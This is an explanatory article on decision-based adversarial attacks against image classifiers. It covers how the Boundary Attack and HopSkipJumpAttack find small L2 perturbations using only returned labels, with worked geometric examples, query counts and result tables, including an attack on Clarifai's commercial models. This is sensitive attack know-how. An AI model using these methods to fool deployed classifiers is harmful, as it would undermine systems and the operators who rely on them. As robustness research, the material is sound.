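# Decision-based boundary attacks and the L2 norm as a measure of how visible an adversarial perturbation is

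## What is a decision-based attack, and why is its success measured as a distance?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label such as "tiger cat" or "school bus". An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, though a person would usually still name the object correctly. The alteration is the adversarial perturbation. A decision-based attack, or hard-label attack, searches for such a perturbation using only the labels the classifier returns. The attacker repeatedly submits an image, reads the label and changes the image. Each submission is a query.

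The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, was the first decision-based attack to work on large networks and ordinary photographs. In one demonstration, they tried to make a network label a photograph of a tiger cat as a Dalmatian. They started from a photograph of a real Dalmatian and moved it step by step towards the cat photograph, keeping only the steps that left the label unchanged. After about 10,000 queries, a person would see only a cat in the picture, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian. This was a targeted attack because it had to produce one chosen wrong label, whereas an untargeted attack may end on any wrong label.

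A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, three per pixel, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions with different labels, and the decision boundary is the surface between them. The straight line from the cat photograph to the Dalmatian photograph crosses the boundary where the label changes. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) defines the boundary through the scores that a network computes internally, one per label, before it returns the label with the highest score. The boundary is the set of images for which the highest score among the wrong labels equals the score of the original label.

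### What the attacker can observe

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. A gradient gives, for every pixel value, how fast the network's error grows as that value rises, so the attacker can use it to choose how to change the image. An attacker with score access sees only the confidence the classifier assigns to its labels, but can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the confidence changes. An attacker can also train or download a similar network, use its gradients to build an adversarial example, and rely on that example fooling the target too, as it often does. This can work without querying the target, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) gives that as a reason for the interest in such attacks. Finally, the attacker may see only the labels the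 classifier outputs.

*A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) classifies substitute-model attacks as decision-based, since an attacker can train the substitute on the target's labels. *GuidedRay* (2026) and the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (2025) treat the two as separate categories. Separating them makes more sense when discussing distance, because an attack on a substitute explores the substitute's boundary, and the target's boundary may lie elsewhere.

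Brendel and colleagues argued for using only the predicted label because defenders can easily obstruct attacks that need more information. They can insert a step that has no usable gradient, add randomness that spoils estimates made from scores, or train the network on adversarial examples from several substitute models. The label is harder to withhold, because a classifier that returns no label is useless. However, randomness can also obstruct attacks that use only labels. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) name randomised models as the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail.

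Their other argument was that the setting is realistic, and many later papers repeat it. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) point to Google Photos, which labelled users' pictures without showing scores. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks (attacks without access to the model's internals), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) describe a face-recognition tool that answers only "match" or "mismatch". In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add medical-imaging systems and Apple's Core ML as cases where the provider deliberately hides confidence values.

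The label-only setting does not describe deployed systems in general. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) examines the interfaces of companies including OpenAI, Clarifai and Google, and concludes that most commercial ones return probabilities because customers want to discard low-confidence answers. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) also notes that computer-vision services often expose their top few scores. Brendel and colleagues tried their attack on Clarifai, a commercial service that returned scores, but they withheld the scores from the algorithm. The label-only setting fits products that show users only a verdict much better than it fits paid programming interfaces. But a label-only attack can also run on a system that returns scores, because such a system still reveals its top label.

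An attacker who sees only the top label needs many more queries. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With all the probabilities visible, the median attack took 11,550 queries; with only the top label visible, it took 2.7 million and succeeded somewhat less often. Later methods need far fewer, and NIST now puts recent black-box attacks at typically under 1,000 queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still gives a figure of up to tens of thousands for label-only attacks, with nearly all the queries close copies of one another, a pattern that an operator can watch for. These figures probably differ partly because some attackers require smaller perturbations than others.

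### Why distance is the score

A decision-based attack starts from an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original. If the attack needs the label "Dalmatian", it can start from a photograph of a Dalmatian. If any wrong label will do, Brendel and colleagues draw random noise until the classifier gives it a label other than the original's. Since nearly every run would succeed if judged by its label alone, the attack is judged by the distance between the final image and the original, with a smaller distance being better.

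A perturbation is usually measured by a norm, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the norms in common use. For example, if an attack changes the pixels of a three-pixel grey image from brightness 100, 150 and 200 to 103, 150 and 196, on a scale from 0 to 255, the perturbation is (3, 0, −4).

- The L0 norm is the number of pixels that changed: 2.
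- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes: √(3² + 0² + (−4)²) = √25 = 5.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change: max(3, 0, 4) = 4.

The Boundary Attack shrinks the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to thousands of dimensions. Because the L2 norm squares each change, it can stay small when every pixel changes slightly. The L∞ norm doesn't depend on how many pixels changed. Carlini and Wagner use a brightness scale from 0 to 1, on which the L2 norm in the example is 5/255, or about 0.02, so a norm is hard to interpret without its scale.

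### The optimisation problem

Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and C for the label that the classifier returns. The attacker's problem is then:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂ subject to C(x′) ≠ C(x)

where every pixel value of x′ must also stay within the valid range. In a targeted attack the condition becomes C(x′) = t, with t the chosen label. Chen and colleagues put the condition into a function φ(x′) that equals 1 when the altered image succeeds and −1 when it does not.

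The problem is older than decision-based attacks. Carlini and Wagner recount that Szegedy and colleagues posed it for neural networks in the work that first described adversarial examples for image classifiers, and found the condition on the label very hard to handle directly. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty, minimising c‖x′ − x‖₂² plus a loss that falls as the network gets closer to predicting the target label, and tried several values of the constant c. This requires a loss that varies smoothly with the image. An attacker without scores cannot compute such a loss, and Li and colleagues describe the standard loss functions as ill-defined in the label-only setting.

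The attacker holds both images and can compute the distance between them without any query. The difficulty lies in meeting the condition. Suppose a classifier gives "tiger cat" a confidence of 97%, and the attacker alters a few pixels. An attacker who can see scores might read 96.8% and know that the change helped. An attacker who can see only labels would still read "tiger cat", whether the change had helped or made matters worse. Mathematically, φ is flat on both sides of the boundary and jumps at the boundary, so it has no slope to follow. Labels flip only close to the boundary, as *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) points out, so the attacker can learn from a small change to the image only there. Chen and colleagues therefore consider the problem harder than ordinary optimisation without gradients, where each trial at least returns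 a number.

The simplest way to get a number out of yes-or-no answers is a binary search. It tests the midpoint of the line between an image with the right label and one with a wrong label, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries locate a crossing to within about a thousandth of the line's length. Ilyas and colleagues used a method that takes more queries. They added random noise to many copies of the current image and used the share of copies that kept the target label as a substitute for the missing score, which largely explains their 2.7 million queries. The Boundary Attack needs no score and uses the label only to accept or reject random steps.

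### Smallest perturbation or fixed budget

An attack that solves the problem above is a minimal-norm attack. Much of the work on defences instead uses fixed-budget attacks. The evaluator sets a maximum size ε, and the attack searches for any perturbation within that size that changes the label, usually by maximising the network's loss. The attack either succeeds or fails on each image, and robust accuracy is the share of images in the test set that the model still labels correctly.

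A minimal-norm attack is more informative because it yields a distance for each image. If it returns 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 2.0 and 3.1 for five images, the median distance is 1.3, and we can read off the robust accuracy at any budget: 60% at 1.0 and 20% at 2.5. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) counts this among the approach's advantages. The choice of budget can matter a good deal. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied the L2 budget of a standard benchmark on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. However, a minimal-norm attack has a harder task, as *AttackBench* (2024) notes, because it must find a wrong label and also keep the perturbation as small as possible.

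Decision-based attacks may or may not set a limit on the size of the perturbation. The attack by Liu and colleagues does, and it fails if it finds no perturbation within that limit before its queries run out. The Boundary Attack has no limit and keeps shrinking the perturbation it has found.

A decision-based attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. If the attack finds an adversarial image at distance 2.0, the smallest successful perturbation is at most 2.0, but it could be 0.3, because failing to find a closer image doesn't prove that none exists. Establishing a lower bound requires a proof that no image within a certain distance changes the label, and Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, observe that methods for computing the exact minimum do not scale to large networks.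 In practice, researchers therefore use the distance the attack found in place of the true minimum, so a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

### Two claims that rest on the norm

The first claim is that one defence is stronger than another. If the nearest wrong label lies further away, an attacker has to change the image more, and Carlini and colleagues give the mean or median of the minimum distance as one of the two common definitions of robustness. *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the usual shortcut of running an attack and taking the distance it finds as the model's score. Brendel and colleagues did this for defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the softened outputs of another, using the median squared L2 distance per pixel value as the score. On handwritten digits it rose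 from 0.0036 without the defence to 0.0042 with it, and on CIFAR-10 from 0.0000056 to 0.000013. They called the perturbation sizes fairly similar and concluded that the defence added no significant robustness. That is easy to accept for the digits, but the CIFAR-10 score more than doubled, so the norm itself became about one and a half times as large, and whether that counts as "similar" is a matter of judgement.

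The second claim is that a smaller perturbation is harder to see. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) describes most decision-based attacks as searching for the smallest perturbation to make the attack stealthier. Carlini and Wagner, more cautiously, relied on earlier work for the view that these norms roughly approximate perceptual distance. They added that none of the norms measures it perfectly, and declined to say which is best.

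The same number is used for both claims, but they need different evidence. A claim about defences concerns where a model's boundary lies, which could in principle be settled without showing anyone a picture, while a claim about visibility can only be tested by experiments with viewers. Two models can also differ in robustness without any visible difference in the perturbations that fool them. Carlini and Wagner got an ImageNet network to mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a difference of one brightness level in 255, which they describe as impossible to detect visually. If another network were fooled by a perturbation half that size, it would be less robust, but nobody could tell by looking at the images.

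## How does the Boundary Attack shrink a perturbation using labels alone?

A binary search along the line between the original image and a mislabelled one finds where the label changes on that line, but the boundary may be much closer to the original elsewhere. For example, imagine that images are points on a plane, with the original at (0, 0), and that the classifier mislabels every point whose first coordinate is at least 1. A search along the line from (2, 4) to the original stops at (1, 2), which is √5 (about 2.24) from the original, although the nearest mislabelled point, (1, 0), is at a distance of 1. Brendel and colleagues note that simple attacks of this kind, which search along one random direction, produce perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of gradient-based attacks.

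The Boundary Attack shrinks the perturbation by taking a random walk. At every step it holds an image that meets the attacker's condition. The paper calls any such image adversarial, even a photograph of a Dalmatian labeled "Dalmatian". The attack proposes small random changes that also bring the image slightly closer to the original, and keeps only those that leave it adversarial. This is a form of rejection sampling, and the distance to the original never grows. Most earlier attacks instead started at the original and moved away from it until the label changed.

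### The starting image

Brendel and colleagues start an untargeted attack from random noise in which every pixel value between 0 and 255 is equally likely. Foolbox, the software library that holds the reference implementation, now by default blends more and more random noise into the original image until the label changes, so the attack starts closer to the original.

In a targeted attack, the choice of starting photograph matters when queries are scarce. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, searched a collection of photographs for the one in the target class closest to the original photograph, then ran a binary search to the boundary, which usually took fewer than ten queries. The Boundary Attack did better in their tests than in earlier ones, and they suggest that this starting point or their choice of step sizes may be the reason.

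The condition can be any yes-or-no test, and can involve more than one label, provided that the attacker can find one input that passes it. Brendel and colleagues mention requiring that the original label be absent from the classifier's top few labels or, outside vision, that a speech recogniser get some share of the words wrong.

### One step of the walk

Write x for the original image, x′ for the current adversarial one and η for the change that the attack proposes. Brendel and colleagues want η to be as random as possible under three constraints:

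1. Every pixel value of x′ + η stays between 0 and 255.
2. ‖η‖₂ = δ · ‖x′ − x‖₂. The length of the change is a fraction δ of the current distance.
3. ‖x′ − x‖₂ − ‖x′ + η − x‖₂ = ε · ‖x′ − x‖₂. The change shortens the distance by a fraction ε.

Both step sizes are relative, so the steps shrink automatically as the image nears the original. (The paper's pseudocode defines its distance as the squared norm, but δ and ε work as fractions only with the plain norm, which the published implementations use.)

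Sampling from exactly this distribution is difficult, so the attack approximates it with a sideways step followed by an inward one:

1. Draw an independent random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for every pixel value, and scale the whole set to length δ · ‖x′ − x‖₂.
2. Project the result onto the sphere that is centred on the original and passes through the current image. The image has now moved sideways, and its distance to the original is what it was before.
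3. Move a fraction ε of the way straight towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if it is still adversarial. Otherwise return to x′.

The geometry of the projection is simple. Implementations first remove from the random step whatever part of it points towards or away from the original, which leaves η at a right angle to x′ − x. By Pythagoras, the point x′ + η then lies at √(1 + δ²) times the old distance. Dividing its offset from the original by √(1 + δ²) puts it back on the sphere, and multiplying by (1 − ε) makes the inward move:

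x′ₙₑw = x + (1 − ε) · (x′ − x + η) / √(1 + δ²)

ARES, another library of attacks, uses the same factor in its projection. On images, the attack must also clip pixel values to the valid range, which slightly distorts the geometry.

The attack steps sideways because an image on the boundary usually can't move straight toward the original. Brunner and colleagues describe the adversarial region as often cone-shaped, and say that each step of the walk searches for a sideways direction that leads deeper into it. The image must move deeper before it has room to approach the original without crossing the boundary.

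### The example worked through

In the plane example, points with a first coordinate of at least 1 are adversarial. If the attack starts at (1, 2) with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, moving 5% of the way straight towards the origin would lead to (0.95, 1.90), which is no longer adversarial.

In two dimensions there are only two sideways directions. The attack tries one of them:

- The distance is 2.236, so the sideways step has length 0.2236. At a right angle to the line from the original, that is the step (0.2, −0.1), which leads to (1.2, 1.9).
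- This point is slightly too far out, at 2.247. Dividing by √1.01 gives (1.194, 1.891), back at distance 2.236.
- Multiplying by 0.95 gives (1.134, 1.796), or about (1.13, 1.80).

The first coordinate is above 1, so the attack keeps the point. The distance has dropped from 2.24 to 2.12. The total move has length 0.244, slightly more than the 0.224 the second constraint requires. Brendel and colleagues accept this mismatch because the constraint holds approximately when both step sizes are small and the image has many pixels.

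The opposite sideways step, (−0.2, 0.1), leads to (0.796, 2.090) after projection. The classifier labels that point correctly, so the attack discards it and stays at (1, 2).

The attack can also accept a step in the wrong direction. Suppose the next step goes the right way again and reaches (1.242, 1.590). There is now enough room to step sideways, back towards the upper left, then move inward and still be adversarial at (1.024, 1.621). This point is closer to the original than the last one, so the attack keeps it, even though the step has used up most of the room gained by earlier steps. The walk gets close to (1, 0) only because steps in bad directions are rejected more often than steps in good ones.

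### Tuning δ and ε

If the current image lies on the boundary and the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of all sideways steps will land on the adversarial side, as one of the two did at (1, 2). Brendel and colleagues use this to set δ. They test the image after the sideways step, before moving inwards, and track how often it is still adversarial. A rate well below 50% suggests that the boundary curves within the length of the step, so they reduce δ. If the rate is close to 50% or higher, they increase δ, because longer steps move the image farther along the boundary.

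They tune ε in the same way, using the share of inward moves that succeed, but the paper gives no target rate. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, again use roughly 50%. Their version also draws several candidates at a time and keeps the adversarial one closest to the original.

In Foolbox, both step sizes start at 0.01, and the attack adjusts them by multiplying or dividing by 1.5. ARES has rules for raising a step size when more than 50% of attempts succeed and lowering it when fewer than 20% do, but these rules never apply because the published code doesn't record whether an attempt succeeded. By default, ARES stops the attack after 20 iterations. These two implementations of the Boundary Attack can therefore return very different distances for the same image.

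The attack has converged when ε approaches zero. The plane example shows why ε shrinks. The point (1, 0.1) is 1.005 from the original, and the nearest adversarial point is at distance 1, so a perfect step could shorten the distance by only about 0.5%. From (1, 0.01), a perfect step could shorten it by only 0.005%. At (1, 0), a sideways step of any size δ lands at a point whose first coordinate is 1/√(1 + δ²), which is below 1, so every step fails. Foolbox stops when ε falls below 0.0000001. Since ε starts at 0.01, it must be reduced 29 more times than it is increased to get there.

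A tiny ε shows only that the attack cannot find a better image nearby. Because the walk accepts only steps that shorten the distance, it cannot leave a poor position to search elsewhere. Foolbox stops after 25,000 steps by default, even if ε has not become small.

Brunner and colleagues found that adjusting the steps by success rate made the attack worse below 15,000 queries, because the rates were too noisy. They judged this tuning better suited to reaching near-zero perturbations than to saving queries. Instead, they started with a larger sideways step (0.05) and a smaller inward one (0.002), cut both as failures accumulated, and restored them after every success. This worked well early on but wasted queries after about 10,000, because each success restored steps that had become too large.

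### How it compared with gradient attacks in 2017

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three white-box methods. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and searches along it for the smallest step that changes the label. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network's boundaries as flat and steps towards the nearest one. The Carlini–Wagner attack runs a long optimisation from several starting points.

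The score was the median squared L2 norm per pixel value, as in the test of defensive distillation, so lower is better for the attacker. The scores are based on 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and 250 from ImageNet. VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 are standard ImageNet networks.

| Untargeted attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (×10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3 (×10⁻⁷) |
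|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The Boundary Attack ranked first on CIFAR-10 and second everywhere else. It did worst on the digits, where its score was 1.64 times that of Carlini–Wagner. Because the score is a squared norm, the norm was only about 1.28 times as large. Bethge Lab's *2.1 Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, a short summary from the authors' research group, says the median perturbation is always within a factor of two of the best attack's, which matches the table.

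How impressive this result is depends on how well the gradient attacks performed. Brendel and colleagues ran Carlini–Wagner with its default settings, and DeepFool, which needs far less computation, beat it on four of the five networks. This suggests that the default settings could have been improved, at least on ImageNet. A safer conclusion is that labels alone were enough to match the gradient attacks of 2017 as people ordinarily ran them.

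In the targeted comparison, the target on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was the next label in order, so an MNIST 3 had to be classified as a 4 and a 9 as a 0. On ImageNet, the target was a random label, the same for both attacks.

| Targeted attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.8 | 30 | 57 |
| Boundary Attack | 6.5 | 33 | 99 |

Here the Boundary Attack's perturbations were larger on all three, by the widest margin on VGG-19, where their norm was about 1.3 times as large. Both attacks also needed much larger perturbations when targeted than when untargeted. On VGG-19 the Boundary Attack's score rose from 2.9 to 99, which makes the norm nearly six times as large. With 1,000 labels, an untargeted attack can usually find a wrong one close by, but a targeted attack must reach a label drawn at random, which is seldom close.

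### Does the starting point matter?

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on a single image. The runs settled in essentially two different minima, at similar distances from the original, so for that image the randomness of the walk had little effect on the distance it found.

The plane produces the same behaviour if points with a second coordinate of at least 1.1 are also adversarial. The closest adversarial point is still (1, 0), but (0, 1.1) is now a local minimum at distance 1.1, because every small move from there either increases the distance or restores the correct label. A walk from (1, 2) may end at either point, depending on the direction of its early steps.

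"Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks" takes the ten runs as a sign that the attack is very stable with respect to its starting point. The distance was stable across these runs, but two runs could return visibly different perturbations for the same image. Ten runs on one image also cannot show how often the minima lie at very different distances.

### The attack on Clarifai

Brendel and colleagues then attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, whose architecture and training data they did not know. One recognised more than 500 brands, and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. The team chose pictures with a clearly visible logo or face, cropped them to a square, reduced them to 100 by 100 pixels and checked that Clarifai's models identified them correctly. The attack succeeded if the model's top answer became a different brand or person, or if the model identified no brand or person.

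The attack produced adversarial images for both models, and the paper shows five for each. Clarifai's models were harder to attack than networks such as VGG-19. For a few pictures, including ones with the Shell and SAP logos, the score was around 10⁻⁷, as on ImageNet. For most it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the norm per pixel value was 100 to 300 times as large. The paper reports "slightly noticeable noise" in some of the images but describes most as close to indistinguishable from the originals.

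That was the authors' own impression of their pictures, and they did not test it with viewers. The experiment shows that the method works on a commercial model that the attacker knows nothing about, but the paper does not give a success rate or a query count for Clarifai.

### The cost in queries

To compare costs, Brendel and colleagues counted how often each attack ran ResNet-50 on an image (a forward pass, which for a label-only attacker is a query) and how often it computed a gradient (a backward pass). The figures are averages over 20 images:

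| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | about 7 | about 37 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 |

Much of the difference comes from the number of dimensions. In the plane, one of the two sideways directions was exactly right. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, so a random direction is almost at a right angle to the useful one. Typically only about 1/√150,528, or 1/388, of the sideways step points in the useful direction. The step therefore gains very little room, and the inward step that follows has to be correspondingly small.

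Brendel and colleagues added that the attack needs far fewer queries if the attacker only wants a perturbation that is hard to see. They plotted the distance over the course of the attack for 12 images and described very few steps as sufficient for nearly imperceptible changes. "Few" has to be read against a total of more than a million. Chen and colleagues later measured the attack's median L2 norm at fixed numbers of queries, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and residual networks (ResNets) as the targets:

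| Boundary Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |

The attack progresses slowly at first. On ImageNet, the untargeted attack shortened the distance by 13% between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, then cut it to about a twelfth by 20,000. The noisy step-size tuning that Brunner and colleagues describe may explain some of the delay. The targeted attack on ImageNet had only about halved its distance by 20,000 queries, so the Dalmatian image that turned into a cat after 10,000 was probably an easier case than most.

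Brunner and colleagues got similar results with their own settings. They counted a targeted attack on an ImageNet network as successful once the L2 norm of the perturbation fell below 25.89. The original Boundary Attack reached this threshold for 33% of 1,000 images within 15,000 queries. They found it too slow for a competition that allowed only 1,000 queries per image. In their example, the starting image was still clearly visible at the end.

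These budgets are closer to those researchers now use to test such attacks. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* compares methods at 1,000 to 20,000 queries, a small fraction of what the Boundary Attack used to reach its 2017 scores. Chen and colleagues trace part of the Boundary Attack's inefficiency to its rejected steps. When a step fails, the attack discards it and draws another at random, without using the information that the failed step's direction leads out of the adversarial region.

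## How can yes-or-no answers reveal which way the boundary faces?

HopSkipJumpAttack, by Chen and colleagues, uses both failed and successful steps. It submits a batch of small random changes to a point on the boundary and combines the resulting labels to estimate the direction that leads most directly into the adversarial region.

That direction is the gradient of S(x′), the margin by which an altered image x′ succeeds. In an untargeted attack, S is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the original label. In a targeted attack, it is the score of the target label minus the highest of the other scores. S is positive for adversarial images and zero on the boundary. The attacker never sees S itself, but can observe the function φ, which gives only its sign. On the boundary, the gradient of S is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the adversarial side.

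### Averaging the probes

At a boundary point x′, the attack draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1, and submits the probe x′ + r·u_b for each of them, where r is a small probe size. It then averages the directions, with a weight of +1 if the probe was adversarial and −1 if it was not:

g = (1/B) · Σ φ(x′ + r·u_b) · u_b

In the plane example, where the boundary lies at a first coordinate of 1, four probes around (1, 2) with r = 0.1 give:

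| Direction | Probe | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (0.9, 2) | −1 | (1, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1.06, 2.08) | +1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.94, 2.08) | −1 | (0.6, −0.8) |

The contributions add up to (3.2, 0), so the average is (0.8, 0), which points straight across the boundary. The failed probe in the second row counts as much as the successful one in the first. The vertical parts cancel exactly only because the last two directions mirror each other. With random directions they cancel approximately, and more probes improve the approximation.

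### One iteration

1. Run a binary search between the current adversarial image and the original, and keep the point just on the adversarial side of the boundary.
2. Send the probes and compute g. The first iteration uses 100 probes, and iteration t uses 100·√t.
3. Move from the boundary point in the direction of g, by the current distance to the original divided by √t. If the new image is not adversarial, halve the step until it is.
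4. Run a binary search towards the original again, which begins the next iteration.

From (1, 2), the first step has length √5, or 2.236, and leads to (3.236, 2). This is further from the original than before, but a binary search along the line from there to the origin finds the boundary at (1, 0.618), only 1.18 from the original. With equally good estimates, the second iteration reaches a distance of 1.06 and the third 1.02. The Boundary Attack's first successful step reduced the distance only from 2.24 to 2.12, though it took far fewer queries than four probes and a binary search.

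The probes in a batch do not depend on one another's labels, so an attacker can send them all at once, whereas the steps of the Boundary Attack must run one after another. Chen and colleagues also give an L∞ version, which moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the corresponding entry of g.

### Points slightly off the boundary

A binary search never lands exactly on the boundary. If it stops at (1.07, 2), the fourth probe is at (1.01, 2.08), which is adversarial, so three of the four weights are +1. The vertical parts of the two slanted directions no longer cancel, and the average becomes (0.5, 0.4), about 39 degrees from the true direction.

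Chen and colleagues reduce this error by subtracting a baseline, the average label φ̄ of the whole batch:

ĝ = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ(x′ + r·u_b) − φ̄) · u_b

Here φ̄ is 0.5, so the weights become 0.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The single failure now counts three times as much as each success, and the estimate is (0.67, 0.27), about 22 degrees off. If every probe gets the same label, the formula returns zero, as it should, because such a batch contains no information about the boundary. A third theorem in the paper shows that the baseline lowers the variance of the estimate once the labels are uneven enough, which with 100 probes means a split of about 60 to 40.

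### How large the probes can be

The probes have to be small because the method treats the boundary as flat over their length. Theorem 2 makes this precise. It assumes that x′ lies exactly on the boundary and that the gradient of S changes smoothly nearby, by at most L times the distance moved. Take the average of g over all possible draws of the probes. The cosine of the angle between that average and the true gradient is then at least

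1 − (9/8) · (L · r · d / ‖∇S‖)²

where d is the number of pixel values. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 means that they are at a right angle.) As r goes to zero, the cosine goes to 1. Since r appears multiplied by d, an image with four times as many pixel values needs probes a quarter as long to keep the same guarantee.

The probes must also be large enough relative to the gap that the binary search leaves between the image and the boundary. Like the Boundary Attack's sideways steps, a random probe of length r typically moves only about r/√d toward or away from the boundary. If the image is much further from the boundary than that, almost every probe returns the same label. Chen and colleagues therefore set r to the current distance divided by d, and stop the binary search when the remaining gap is about r/√d.

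For a 224 by 224 colour image at a distance of 40, this makes r about 0.00027 on a scale from 0 to 1, where one grey level is 0.0039. The whole probe, spread over 150,528 values, has a length of about a fifteenth of a grey level. A system that accepts only ordinary image files, which store whole grey levels, would round nearly all of it away.

In practice, the attack seems to work with larger probes than the bound suggests. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, adapted the attack to classifiers with random outputs, where one wrong label can send a binary search into the wrong half. They found they could enlarge the probes by several orders of magnitude on networks for digits and CIFAR-10 with little effect on the final distances. Chen and colleagues had compared five probe sizes, from a hundredth to a hundred times their recommended one, and found that the recommended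 size gave the best-aligned estimates on average. Together, these results suggest that the attack can tolerate a less accurate direction.

### How accurate the estimate is on real images

It has to tolerate a good deal of error. Theorem 2 is about the average over all possible batches, and a single batch can be far off. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive an approximation for the expected cosine. When the labels contain no noise and the point lies on the boundary, it reduces to

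1 / √(1 + π(d − 1) / (2B))

With 100 probes, that gives 0.27 for a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.02 for an ImageNet image. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) get the same 0.02 from their own bound in *QEBA*. At 0.02, the estimated direction is nearly 89 degrees away from the true one. The attack would need about 79,000 probes per estimate to reduce that angle to 60 degrees.

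A cosine of 0.02 is about eight times the typical alignment of a single random direction, which is 1/388 on such an image. It is also almost always positive, while a random sideways step leads away from the adversarial region about as often as into it. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, found large errors in a later attack that uses the same estimator, and suggests that it works anyway because the estimate still points roughly towards a very large adversarial region.

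A poor estimate can nevertheless move the image farther from the original, because the algorithm checks that the new point is adversarial but not that it is closer. In the plane, if the current point is (1, 0.2), at a distance of 1.02, and the estimate is (0.2, 0.98), nearly parallel to the boundary, a step of length 1.02 leads to about (1.2, 1.2). The attack accepts that point because it is adversarial, and the binary search ends near (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41. In the Boundary Attack, the distance never grows in this way. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023), in *CGBA*, list this among the weaknesses of attacks that follow an estimated direction.

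### What the convergence theorem covers

Theorem 1 covers an idealised attack that knows the true gradient. It assumes a classifier with two labels and a twice-differentiable function S whose gradient changes smoothly and stays above some minimum size everywhere on the boundary. The step length at iteration t must be the current distance multiplied by t^(−q), with q strictly between 1/2 and 1. Then the angle between the boundary and the line from the original to the current image approaches a right angle. One minus the cosine of the angle between this line and the perpendicular to the boundary is at most a constant times t^(q−1).

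Where the line meets the boundary at a right angle, a small move along the boundary doesn't change the distance to first order, so the point is stationary. The nearest adversarial image is a stationary point, but so is a local minimum such as (0, 1.1) in the plane example with two minima. The theorem doesn't rule out the attack ending at a local minimum like this.

Unlike the idealised algorithm, the real one uses an estimate in place of the gradient and sets q to exactly 1/2, the endpoint that Theorem 1 excludes. Theorem 1 gives a convergence rate for the idealised algorithm, but no theorem in the HopSkipJumpAttack paper gives one for the real algorithm. *Sign-OPT* (2019), which presents a rival attack, therefore overstates its objection that HopSkipJumpAttack comes with an analysis of bias and variance but no convergence rate.

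The evidence for this step length is therefore mostly experimental. On a CIFAR-10 network, setting the step to the distance divided by √t worked better than dividing by t, keeping the step in fixed proportion to the distance, or using any of three constant step lengths. Searching over many step lengths in every iteration eventually made progress about as fast, but used extra queries at the start.

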